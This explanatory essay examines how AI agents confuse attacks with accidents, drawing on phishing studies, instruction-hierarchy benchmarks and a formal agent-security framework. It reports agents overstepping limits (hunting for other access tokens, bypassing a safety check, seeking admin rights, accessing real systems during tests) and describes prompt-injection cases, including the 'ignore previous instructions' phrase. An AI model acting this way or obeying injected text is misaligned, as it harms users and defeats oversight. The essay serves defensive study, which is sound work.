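# Why AI agents misjudge malicious and accidental actions, and how system design can limit the harm

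## Agents, permissions and four causes of a harmful action

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, which are pieces of software that read or change things outside the model, such as a mailbox, a folder of files or a bank account. An agent that misreads a request can delete the folder, send a private document to a stranger or pay the wrong person, whereas a chatbot would just give a bad answer. Some of these harms begin with an attacker, who plants deceptive text where the agent will read it. Others happen without anyone intending harm, when a request is vague, the agent goes further than the user intended, and it has permission to take that action. Permission means what the system allows an agent to read, change, send or spend.

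People get into both kinds of trouble too. They use context, the circumstances that give an action its meaning, to tell an attack from a mistake, but less reliably than they tend to think. The two main questions are how much worse agents are at that judgement and how far the design of the surrounding system can limit the harm when it fails.

### The person who clicks

The nearest human parallel is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that appears trustworthy to obtain a password, a payment or a click on a malicious link. *Phishing*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a typical case. The accounts team of a construction company received an email about a document that supposedly needed urgent review. One employee forwarded it to a colleague responsible for paying invoices, who downloaded and opened the file. From the colleague's workstation, the attacker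 compromised 283 systems and 16 accounts, 12 of them privileged, and encrypted databases containing personal information on up to 113,000 people.

Neither employee meant any harm. Nor did the staff of a financial company of about 4,000 people described in *Phishing attacks*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The company received 1,800 emails posing as an urgent invoice, and a filter stopped 1,750 of them. Staff clicked on 14 of the 50 that got through, but this did almost no harm. The malware failed on 13 machines because their software was up to date, and the company found and cleaned the one infected device within hours.

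The two firms differed in several ways (the construction company, for example, never checked that the malware was gone once its protection software reported success), but permissions explain part of the gap between such cases. The NCSC writes that the damage an attacker can do is "proportionate to the privileges allocated to the credentials they have stolen". The same guidance advises against blaming people who click, because the threat of punishment doesn't change their reasons for clicking, such as being busy or stressed.

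### The agent loop

An agent can be in that accounts clerk's position many times an hour. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The user types a request. The software around the model, called the harness, combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt. The model responds with text, which is either a final reply or a tool call, meaning a request in a fixed format to run a certain tool with certain inputs. If the model makes a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a reply that contains no tool call.

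Anthropic's developer documentation gives an example in which a user asks an agent, in a single sentence, to fix the failing tests in one file. The model requests a test run, and three tests fail. It requests the contents of two files, then an edit and a second test run. All the tests pass, and the model writes a one-line report. Larger jobs can involve dozens of calls, with the model choosing each one based on the last result.

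To open a file or move money, the model produces a request, which the harness either carries out or refuses. Everything a tool returns goes into the context window, the text the model takes as input, alongside the user's own words. If a tool fetches an email from a stranger, the stranger's words become part of the input the model uses to produce its next step.

### Where permissions sit

Permissions apply at two points in this loop. The first is the list of tools. In Anthropic's kit, the operator can approve a tool in advance, block it, or approve only particular commands. When a rule blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The second is the credential, the secret key or token that a tool presents to an outside service. The agent can do whatever the token allows, because a bank's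 server, for example, can verify the token but not whether the payment is sensible.

Telling a model about a limit does not enforce it. Codex describes in the prompt which folders the model may write to, what network access it has and when it should ask the user. It also runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that restricts what commands can reach. Bolin notes that tools the user connects from outside servers run outside this sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. If they don't, an agent can have careful instructions and still use an unrestricted tool.

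The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It emphasises that the privileges an organisation gives its agents directly determine the level of risk. In one scenario, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and the organisation reviewed those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, and through it can alter contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. It differs slightly from phishing, in which the attacker often has to steal a password and then log in. The attacker here may never hold the credential, because the agent uses its own access to carry out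 the actions.

Engineers also use the term "blast radius" for everything that one wrong action can damage. You can learn little about the blast radius from the text that triggers the action. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same string of characters can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Their definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses that someone exploits deliberately or triggers by accident.

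### An assistant that pays the invoices

In a hypothetical example, a small firm gives an assistant access to its mailbox, shared files and bank account. The bank token lets the assistant pay any amount up to the balance to any account. At the end of the month, the office manager types "Pay this month's invoices."

An email in the mailbox appears to come from the firm's timber supplier and states that the supplier has changed banks. The account number in it belongs to a fraudster, and the assistant pays the timber bill into that account. The cleaning company has also sent a genuine invoice twice, and the assistant pays it both times.

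The timber payment is the result of an attack, and the second cleaning payment is an accident. They look alike on the bank statement, because the assistant had permission to make both transfers and each followed a real request from the manager. They differ only afterwards, when the cleaners, unlike the attacker, will probably refund the money.

### Four causes

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post by Anthropic about its coding agent, lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

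An agent is overeager when it tries to help the user but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic draws its examples from an internal log of incidents. One agent hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another ran a command that failed a safety check, then reran it with an option that skips the check. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), describes an agent that was meant to set up read-only access to billing but tried to get full administrative control. Overeager behaviour also occurs outside programming. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a press report about an assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym permitted. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. The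 invoice assistant would be overeager if it split a payment in two to get under the bank's daily limit.

In an honest mistake, the agent is wrong about what its action will affect. For example, it may treat a shared resource as a test copy. The second payment to the cleaners was an honest mistake, because the assistant thought one debt was two. In practice, a mistake can be very hard to distinguish from an overeager act. In Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name on a shared computing cluster and tried to delete it. The agent was guessing which job was the user's, but it was also overeager, since it could have asked.

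Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent serves the attacker instead of the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) likens it to phishing and gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer the night's emails. One email contains misinformation that leads the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use the term more narrowly, for cases in which the model treats an attacker's text as instructions. The fake timber email is a borderline case on their definition, because it contains no instructions, only a false claim that the agent acts on while carrying out the manager's request. The wider definition is more useful here because a defence that looks only for commands would miss that email.

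A misaligned model, as the March post uses the term, pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote then, "We don't currently see this in practice." At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems while running without their usual cyber safeguards during security tests. The preliminary investigation pointed to two alignment failures. The first was motivated reasoning. Testers had told the models that their surroundings were simulated, and when the models met evidence of the real internet, they may have interpreted it to fit that belief. The second was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

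In both failures, the models were trying to solve the exercise that the testers had set, so neither was quite pursuing a goal of its own. That looks like overeager behaviour with far wider effects, and the models' false belief about their surroundings, which the test set-up encouraged, was partly an honest mistake. The four causes sort everyday cases well enough, but serious cases may have several causes at once.

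### Why the defence can be the same

Anthropic writes, "In all four cases, the defense is to block the action." An agent changes the world only when the harness runs a tool call, so a check at that point can prevent the harm without determining why the agent made the call. Suppose a project file contains an instruction to send the project's stored passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent complies. A check can block the call without reading the file, because the user never asked for the passwords to be sent anywhere. The same check would stop an agent that sent them in a misguided attempt to help. Anthropic built an automatic reviewer on this principle and tuned it to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because those were the cases it had examples of.

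The argument is sound, but it assumes that the check can recognise the action as wrong. Sending passwords to an unknown address looks odd to anyone, but paying a timber bill at the end of the month or paying the cleaners does not. The same block would stop the fraud or the duplicate, but the check would need different information to recognise each. It would need the supplier's old account number and a rule about changes to it for the fraud, and a record of what the firm has already paid for the duplicate.

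### Three separate judgements

Discussions of whether an agent "understands" malice tend to conflate three judgements: whether the text the agent reads is hostile, whether the action it is about to take is what the user wants, and, for an observer, why the agent acted as it did.

Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. An assistant might not notice that the timber email is a fraud and still do no damage, if the manager had only asked for a list of the day's mail. An assistant that catches every fraud could still pay the cleaners twice by mistake, because no hostile message is involved. Anthropic's coding agent handles the two problems separately, with one check on what it reads and another on what it is about to do.

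Judging the step also requires deciding whose wishes count. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write anywhere in a company's file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, as its user wanted, and so destroys evidence that the user had no authority to touch. "What the user wants" therefore has to mean what someone entitled to request the action wants. In this scenario, the agent's permissions were the same whether or not the person asking was entitled to the action.

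Records give an observer limited help in finding the cause of a harmful action. In the procurement scenario, the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice. The office manager has the same difficulty with her bank statement. A log that included the emails the assistant read before each payment would probably lead her to the fake email. Even that may not be enough to explain stranger behaviour. A month after disclosing its security-test incidents, Anthropic still could not say to what extent the models had worked out that the internet was real, or whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs. To find out, its researchers were rerunning the models under altered conditions and inspecting their internal states. The company had already tightened its containment and monitoring, but said these measures can catch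 a dangerous action but "don't address why the model took such actions in the first place".

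## How people judge intent from context, and how often they fail

People also have to infer motives from circumstances, such as who is asking and whether such requests are normal. A clerk who reads that a supplier has changed banks cannot see who wrote the email, and a manager who finds a duplicate payment cannot see what the clerk was thinking. Most people make these judgments all day without noticing. They do it well in ordinary cases, but much worse when someone is trying to deceive them.

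### The drive-through window

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2026) imagine a worker at a drive-through restaurant. A customer orders a double cheeseburger and large fries, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker refuses. The essay is mainly about why a language model might comply, but it begins with what protects the worker.

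One account describes three layers of defence. Instinct gives people a rough sense of what is normal and makes them especially careful about large or irreversible losses. Social learning adds a memory of who has helped, cheated or returned a favour. Institutions train workers in procedures, approvals and when to escalate a problem, so they can deal with hundreds of strangers a day without knowing anything about them.

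The worker also uses three kinds of context at once. Perceptual context is what the worker sees and hears, relational context is who is asking, and normative context is what is appropriate in the job. Perceptual context doesn't help much at the window, because the customer demands cash in the same voice and breath as the fries. But the worker knows from relational context that a customer can order food but has no authority over the till, and from normative context that handing the takings to customers is not part of the job. So the worker treats the order for fries as an instruction and the demand for cash as a joke or an attempted theft, probably without having to think about it.

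These kinds of context can conflict. Workers stick to the rules when a customer is angry, giving normative context more weight than perceptual context. But people also obey superiors whose orders they believe break the rules, which puts relational context above normative. A thief can exploit this by changing the setting while keeping the request the same. Schneier and Raghavan suggest arriving with a camera crew to film a commercial, claiming to be the head of security on an audit, or dressing as a bank manager collecting the night's cash. They give even these disguises only a slim chance of success.

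One reason for their confidence is what they call an interruption reflex. When something feels "off", people stop what they were doing on autopilot and look again. A worker who feels this doesn't need to work out what the trick is, because saying "let me ask my boss" is enough and takes a minute or so.

In their essay, Schneier and Raghavan do not measure how often the reflex works, but they acknowledge that people get fooled all the time. They write that successful scams are often slow because the scammer needs time to change how the victim sees the situation. In the "big store" cons of the Depression, teams of swindlers created entire fake businesses. In modern "pig-butchering" frauds, a scammer builds trust over many online conversations before taking the victim's money.

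In the 1990s and 2000s, a caller claiming to be a police officer phoned fast-food restaurants and, over a long conversation, convinced managers to strip-search employees and do other bizarre things. The managers had colleagues around them and plenty of time to sense that something was wrong. But they believed they were members of the public taking orders from an officer, and they let that false relationship outweigh everything they knew about how to treat their staff. Keeping the managers on the line may also have helped the caller, because it left them little chance to ask anyone else.

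People are good at spotting a request that does not fit its setting, as in the drive-through, but that does not mean they are good at spotting attacks in general. An attacker who can fake the setting has a much easier job.

### Accidents and failed attempts

When people do know what someone intended, they give it a great deal of weight. Young and Saxe (2011), in *When ignorance is no excuse*, ran an experiment with 177 people recruited online. Each person read a short story written in the second person and rated how morally wrong the decision to act was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). In one story a cousin comes to dinner, and the danger is an allergy. The researchers varied whether "you" meant to harm the cousin and whether any harm followed. These were the average ratings:

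| | No harm followed | Harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| No harm intended | 2.50 | 3.16 |
| Harm intended | 6.00 | 6.50 |

The failed attempt scored almost twice as high as the accident, although only the accident hurt anyone. The differences between the two columns were small enough to be due to chance.

Other participants read a story about incest, and intent counted for less in their judgments. That difference may not hold up. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, describes later studies that matched the information about intent more carefully and found that intent mattered equally for disgusting and harmful acts. The result for harm is not in similar doubt.

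Outcomes affect judgments of blame more than judgments of wrongness. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) told people about Jenny, who is welding metal in a sculpture class while her partner holds the piece. Different versions of the story separately varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she thought the heat would reach it, and whether it did. Cushman built seven more stories the same way. One group rated how wrong the behaviour was, and another rated how much blame the person deserved. The outcome explained 3% of the variation in wrongness ratings and 22% of the variation in blame ratings.

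The person's belief about what would happen mattered most, explaining 62% of the variation in wrongness and 50% in blame. Desire explained much less. Cushman thinks this is intuitive. If you feed a guest a cake you believe is poisonous, you have done wrong even if you don't want to hurt them. On this view, "I didn't mean any harm" is a weak excuse for someone who expected the harm.

Punishment can depend heavily on luck. Cushman gives the example of two men who drive home drunk from the same bar in Massachusetts and skid off the same icy roads. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine, while the other kills a child and faces at least two and a half years in prison. People seem uneasy about some of luck's influence when they notice it. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* reports experiments in which the effect of the outcome on blame fell by about half when the same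 participants saw both the lucky and the unlucky version. The effect on punishment remained.

All of these experiments have a feature that makes them a generous test of human judgement, which is that the researchers tell the participants what the person in the story believed and wanted. An office manager with a bank statement has to infer it, and the inference picks up things that are poor evidence of intent. Kupfer and colleagues collect several examples:

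- People infer more carelessness from the same conduct when the harm is severe.
- They attribute more recklessness to a speeding driver who causes an accident on the way to hide cocaine than to one who is hurrying to hide an anniversary present.
- Strong political partisans in the United States make less allowance for an accident when the culprit belongs to the other side.
- People who are doing a second mental task can still tell that a harm was accidental, but they judge it more harshly than they otherwise would.

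Kupfer and colleagues interpret this variation as sensible: people work out what someone intended when accuracy matters enough to justify the effort, and otherwise judge by outcomes. That may well explain how the habit evolved, but it is less reassuring about a busy clerk, who has little effort to spare when a careful look would help most. Kupfer and colleagues also point out that real wrongdoing is usually more ambiguous than a story in an experiment, so people probably take even less account of intent outside the laboratory.

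### Kinds of error, and rules that ignore intent

The word "accident" is too broad to be useful for prevention. The psychologist James Reason, whose *Human Error* (1990) shaped much of modern safety work, divided unsafe acts into slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. In a slip, the plan is right but the person carries it out wrongly, as when a clerk means to pay £1,090 but types £1,900. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to mark an invoice as paid. In a mistake, the person does what they planned, but the plan is wrong. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, such as splitting a payment in two to stay under a limit. Reason did not consider violations generally malicious, since people often break safety rules to get the job done, and he treated sabotage separately.

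Each category may need a different remedy. Telling people to be careful does little to prevent slips, because nobody decides to make one, but a confirmation screen for unusual amounts might help the clerk catch them. Even repeated confirmation may not catch a mistake, because the person will confirm what they believe to be correct.

Reason's scheme also shows how close an honest error can be to a successful fraud. A clerk who pays the cleaners twice, or pays the timber bill into a fraudster's account, has made what Reason calls a mistake, because the clerk did what they intended but acted on a false belief. The overeager agent that reran a command with the safety check switched off looks more like a person committing a violation.

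Criminal courts try to distinguish intentional harm from accidental harm. Anglo-American law, as Kupfer and colleagues summarise it, punishes intentional wrongdoing more heavily than recklessness, and recklessness more heavily than negligence, and it usually doesn't punish accidents. The judge or jury therefore has to decide what was in the defendant's mind. This is easier in negligence cases, where the court considers what a reasonable person would have done. In 1971, an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one, even though she was doing her best.

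Strict liability makes intent irrelevant. For example, many American and British jurisdictions used to excuse an owner the first time a dog bit someone, on the assumption that the owner could not have known it was dangerous. Many have since made owners liable for the first bite too, so courts there only have to find out who owned the dog, not what the owner knew. Similar rules cover most breaches of contract, many defective products and, in the United States, the sale of alcohol to minors.

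Lawmakers and scholars defend strict liability mostly on practical grounds. States of mind are hard to prove, and when the fine is small, gathering the evidence can cost more than it is worth. Strict liability also puts the burden on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, which for a dog is nearly always the owner. But it holds some people liable for harm they could not reasonably have foreseen. Legal systems tend to accept this when the activity is dangerous or the penalty is light, and to require proof of a guilty mind when the defendant could go to prison for years.

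Courts can impose some fines without considering intent, an old example of a rule replacing a judgement. This supports Anthropic's argument that the same block can stop a dangerous action whatever caused it. Blocking a payment is much milder than punishing someone, so a payment system can surely ignore intent too when it holds a payment for review.

### A phishing trial with 19,789 employees

The best evidence of how often people fall for deception during a working day comes from companies that send fake phishing emails to their own staff, since experiments with stories can't measure this. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses eight monthly rounds of such emails at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian medical centre, in 2023. The trial covered 19,789 employees, including doctors, nurses and office staff. Each month, every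 employee received one fake email from a set of ten, and clicking the link in it counted as a failure.

The medical centre had randomly assigned the employees to five groups. In four of them, people who clicked saw a training page straight away. The page was either static text or an interactive exercise, and its advice was either general or specific to the email they had just fallen for. In the fifth group, the control, they saw only an error message.

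The training barely helped. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The researchers' statistical model, which allowed for differences between the emails, put the relative reduction at 9.5%. The reduction was unlikely to be due to chance, but the content of the email had a much larger effect. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a notice about a suspended Outlook account, while 30.8% fell for a message about a change to the vacation policy. The compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference. People who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue to retake it.

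Part of the explanation is that most people didn't read the training properly. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on later emails than those who saw one and didn't finish it. The exercise may have taught them something, or people who finish such exercises may be more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues lean slightly towards the first explanation, because people who finished the static pages showed no such benefit, but they leave the question open.

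In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the end of the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails in a row and then fell for the last one.

A careless minority doesn't explain the clicks very well, so retraining those employees or restricting their access probably wouldn't be enough. Across all ten emails, the click rate was roughly one in eight. If all employees were equally likely to click each time, around two-thirds would have clicked at least once by the end. The actual figure is lower, so some people are more cautious than others, but it isn't much lower. Given enough attempts, an attacker can expect to catch most kinds of employee.

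These figures come from one organisation, and clicking on a link is not the same as typing in a password or sending money. The security team had also set the email filter to let the test emails through. In two of the months this exemption failed for one group of staff, and the filter quarantined nearly all of the test emails. The trial therefore measures what people do with an email that has already passed the filter, and gives little evidence of how many real attacks would get that far.

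The differences in how often the emails fooled people fit the drive-through argument fairly well. Almost everyone ignored the warning about a suspended account, which is a well-known kind of phishing email. A memo about vacation policy looks like ordinary work email and need not raise suspicion. But familiarity can't fully explain the differences, since an equally ordinary message about enrolling for benefits fooled only 7.6%, perhaps because people care more about their vacations.

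### Planning for staff who will be fooled

Scott Currie, the medical centre's head of information security, regards successful attacks as inevitable, according to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025). The organisation receives about 30 million emails a month, and its gateway blocks half of them. HealthTech estimates that even with a 99.9% success rate, about 15,000 potentially malicious messages could still reach staff every month. Currie still trains people, but no plausible amount of training would prevent every click on that many messages.

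Organisations therefore add rules that work even when the person applying them has noticed nothing wrong. If the small firm with the timber supplier had a clerk paying its bills, it could adopt a few of these cheaply. For example, it could require the clerk to telephone the supplier, on a number already in the firm's records, before paying into a new account. The clerk would have to call about every change of bank details, whether or not the email seemed suspicious, so a fraudster would have to intercept the call to succeed.

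A spending limit requires even less of the clerk. If the bank refuses any transfer above £2,000 from the clerk's login, one bad payment can cost at most £2,000, whether the cause is fraud or a misplaced decimal point. The limit doesn't prevent smaller losses, so the second payment to the cleaners would probably still go through. Several payments of £1,900 may also get past a limit that applies to each transfer separately. A daily limit on the total prevents this but causes some inconvenience at the end of the month.

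If large payments require a second signature, an attacker has to fool two people. How much protection this adds depends on what the second person checks. Comparing the account number with last month's payment has a good chance of catching the timber fraud, but a second signer adds very little if they read the same forged email or sign because a trusted colleague already has.

It also matters who enforces the rule. The restaurant managers would presumably have said beforehand that they had no business strip-searching anybody, but a convincing caller persuaded them to do it. A clerk who can skip the second signature for a boss in a hurry can also skip it for someone pretending to be the boss. If the bank holds the payment until a second person approves it from a separate login, the clerk cannot skip the approval, however persuasive the caller is.

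Ho and colleagues also suggest that an organisation with limited money may do better to spend it on technical measures than on training, particularly physical security keys for logging in and password managers that fill in a password only at the correct web address. Even if an employee believes a fake login page is real, the password manager will leave the password box empty. The employee can still type the password by hand, which is one reason to use a physical key as well. Neither measure would have stopped the timber email, which asked for a payment rather than a password, so somebody at the firm would still have to ring the supplier.

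## What a language model has in place of that judgement

A clerk who doubts a supplier's email can look up an old invoice, ask a colleague or phone the supplier. The clerk also knows without checking that the email came from outside the firm and that the instruction to pay came from the manager. A language model has to work out who said what from a single sequence of text.

### How everything becomes one sequence

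Suppose the manager has typed "Pay this month's invoices" and the assistant has just fetched the mailbox. The harness assembles the prompt and wraps each part in role tags that label it as system instructions, user text, the model's own earlier output or a tool result. A tokeniser then cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary.

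The model uses that number to look up an embedding, a list of values that represents the token in the calculations that follow. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a conventional model has only one embedding per token, so the word "pay" starts with the same values in the manager's request and in the fraudster's email. The role tag can make a difference only in the later layers, which combine each token with the ones before it. There, the values for "pay" in the email can pick up some information from the tool tag in front of it. The model uses the result to calculate which token is likely to come next. The software adds a token and repeats the process until the reply or tool call is complete.

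Training encourages the model to use that trace, but nothing forces it to. By contrast, an operating system can mark a region of memory as data, and the processor will then not run anything stored there. Zverev and colleagues write that current language models have no built-in equivalent, so a model has to learn during training which text to follow as instructions and which to treat as data.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces role tags back to a formatting trick. Early models continued whatever text they received, so a model given "What is 1+1?" might respond with "What is 2+2?". Users got better answers by typing "User:" and "Assistant:" into the prompt, and developers later replaced these labels with formal tags. The tags now also indicate authority. System instructions take priority over the user's, and the model may use information in tool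 results but should never follow instructions in them.

Individual words are a poor guide to their source. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compared collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the messages, depending on the tokeniser. The paper uses this to support a formal argument that models with shared embeddings cannot separate instructions from data. The measurement supports a weaker claim, since users' messages are full of requests and would be expected to share many words with instructions. It shows that a word's role can't be identified from the word alone, but the surrounding text might still indicate it.

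### How well models keep instructions and data apart

The broadest recent test is *IH-Benchmark* (2026), by McCauley, Kan and Martin of HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems. It tested 32 model configurations on two kinds of conflict between instructions. In the first, the system instructions set a rule and the user asked for something that broke it. In the second, the user asked for something ordinary, such as a summary of the latest emails, and a tool returned text containing an instruction the user had not given. A model passed if it followed the instruction with the higher authority.

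On average, the models passed 84.6% of the first kind and 69.6% of the second. The averages conceal very large differences:

| Model | System rule against user | User's task against tool text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

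Some models are therefore very good at this, at least on this test, while others follow nearly any instruction in a tool result. Grok's scores also show that a model can follow its operator's rules fairly reliably and still be easy to redirect with instructions in a document.

Resistance also depended on the kind of instruction. The models resisted 94.0% of instructions in tool results to close other customers' support tickets, but only 45.9% of those to answer in a different language and 45.4% of those to misreport what the tool had returned. A model that reliably recognised where text came from would ignore all three. These models seem instead to have learned which requests are dangerous. Their weak resistance to misreporting is a serious problem for the invoice assistant, because a wrong total in a summary can lead the manager to approve a wrong payment.

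McCauley and colleagues also tried adding a warning about tool results to the system instructions. The average score was 63.4% with no warning, 69.3% with a short one, and 76.2% with a detailed one. Grok's score rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Qwen's stayed between 5% and 6% regardless of the warning. A warning is more text in the same sequence, so it only helps if the model gives it weight.

Models also differ in how they handle conflicts between system and user instructions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models with contradictory instructions about wording and formatting. Some favoured the system instructions, some favoured the user's, and for the rest, the source of the instruction made no difference.

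Ye and colleagues tested how role tags affect models' internal values. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the tags for each of five roles, and trained a simple classifier to tell from those values which tag was present. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to real user messages from 200 conversations. When they put tool tags around those messages, the wording mostly overrode the tag. The classifier still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text was the user's, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool.

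They conclude that models infer roles from style, and that high scores on safety tests come from memorising known attacks. The results for tickets and languages fit this well. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 fit less well, because it also ignored harmless instructions to use emoji or capital letters, which hardly resemble a known attack. But Ye and colleagues examined only four open models of moderate size, and McCauley and colleagues built their conflicts from fixed templates, which an attacker doesn't have to follow. A perfect score on a fixed test therefore doesn't show whether a model relies on memorised attacks. The next section covers how often models give way to determined attackers.

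### A formal account of context

Suppose a model did know the source of every sentence. It would still need to know what each source was entitled to ask for, and whether the next step was part of the job. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, try to write down everything a correct decision depends on. They call it the execution context, and at step $t$ of a task it is

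$$C_t = (p,\ Tr_{t-1},\ M_t,\ E_t,\ S_{auth,t},\ G)$$

| Symbol | Meaning | For the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | The prompt that started the task | "Pay this month's invoices" |
| $Tr_{t-1}$ | The trajectory: each action so far, with its result | The mailbox search, the emails, the payments already made |
| $M_t$ | Memory that lasts from task to task, including system instructions | The firm's standing instructions and last month's notes |
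| $E_t$ | The state of the systems outside the model | The actual bank balance |
| $S_{auth,t}$ | The sources that have proved who they are at this step | The manager while logged in, but not the sender of the timber email |
| $G$ | A graph of which source may access or influence which other | Whether the manager may see the payroll |

In their description of an agent, the model produces its next action from $p$, $Tr_{t-1}$ and $M_t$ alone. The other three are facts about the world, most of which the clerk knows from working there. The model can learn who is logged in, or who may see the payroll, only if text in the first three mentions it, and that text may be wrong or forged.

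Siu and colleagues then define five oracle functions. An oracle here is an imaginary function that always gives the right answer, whether or not anybody can build it:

- $H_p$ takes the prompt and returns the user's objective, which they write $o_0$.
- $H_{Tr}$ returns 1 if the trajectory so far serves that objective, and 0 if it doesn't.
- $H_a$ does the same for the single action the agent is about to take.
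- $I$ identifies which inputs acted as instructions and so led to the action.
- $L$ traces each input to the source or sources it came from.

They use these to state four properties, which they illustrate with an assistant that finds recipes and orders ingredients. Task alignment requires that the user's objective is permitted and that the trajectory still serves it. The assistant violates this if it starts shopping for a skillet because the recipe recommends a particular brand. Action alignment applies to each step. An assistant that only has to suggest recipes should not look up the user's medical records, even if its permissions allow it to.

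Source authorisation requires that the instructions behind an action come from authenticated sources. Data isolation requires that $G$ allows every movement of information the action involves, so the assistant must not mention one user's grocery budget to another user. An action is secure if it satisfies all four properties. The agent's action at every step must satisfy them, because one bad result can corrupt all the later steps.

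The framework lists the information a defence would need, but nobody can compute these functions exactly. Siu and colleagues describe $I$ as an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. They say that a second model acting as judge can approximate $H_a$ but may be inconsistent.

### The same command to delete a file

Their main example is a command to delete a certain file. In one case the file's owner has asked for the deletion. In the other, the agent is reading an untrusted document that contains the same command. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a follow-up by most of the same researchers, put both cases through the four checks:

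| Property | The owner asks | A document contains the command |
|---|---|---|
| Source authorisation | Pass | Fail |
| Task alignment | Pass | Fail |
| Action alignment | Pass | Pass |
| Data isolation | Pass | Pass |

Action alignment passes in the second case because the follow-up measures the action against whatever objective the agent is pursuing at the time, even if an attacker supplied it. Once the agent has adopted the goal of deleting the file, deleting it counts as aligned.

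A filter that reads only the command has to treat the two cases alike, because the command is identical. To show how general the problem is, one of the researchers went through all 45 attack tasks in two standard tests and wrote an innocent scenario for each. One task, for instance, is to change the recipient of a recurring payment, which a user might want after a landlord changes banks. A researcher who sets out to find innocent scenarios will tend to find them, and some are rarer than others. A filter could therefore do better than chance by assuming the more common scenario, but it couldn't be right every time.

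The first paper makes the much bolder claim that any defence which skips even one of the four properties is "structurally incapable" of telling such cases apart. Its own table of results refutes this. A defence that checked only whether the authenticated owner had asked for the deletion would get both cases right without looking at data isolation.

What survives is a weaker claim, that each property may be needed for some case or other. An authenticated user who asks for help with a weapon passes a check on the source, and the agent's actions may all serve the request, so only the rule about permitted objectives stops it. The leaked grocery budget needs a check on where information goes. Source authorisation ought to have a case of its own too, but the formula in the first paper doesn't give it one. For each source $s$ of an instruction, the formula requires

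$$s \in S_{auth,t}\ \ \text{or}\ \ H_a = 1$$

so an instruction from a stranger is acceptable as long as the action serves the user's objective. But the formula already requires $H_a = 1$ separately, as action alignment. If $H_a$ is 1, the source condition is always true, and if $H_a$ is 0, the action has already failed. You could delete the condition without changing a single verdict.

This contradicts one of their own examples. A user asks the recipe assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains the words "use payment method ending in 9876". Siu and colleagues say that paying with this card serves the task, so both alignment properties hold. The formula counts the payment as secure, but they call it a violation because only the user may choose the card.

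The exception is needed because users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a recipe on a website. Nearly every account number the invoice assistant uses also arrives in an email from outside the firm, so a strict rule about sources would stop it paying almost anyone. The lenient rule, however, leaves the whole decision to $H_a$. A perfect oracle would detect that paying a fraudster doesn't pay the timber bill, but a real check that reads only the same email as the assistant probably wouldn't.

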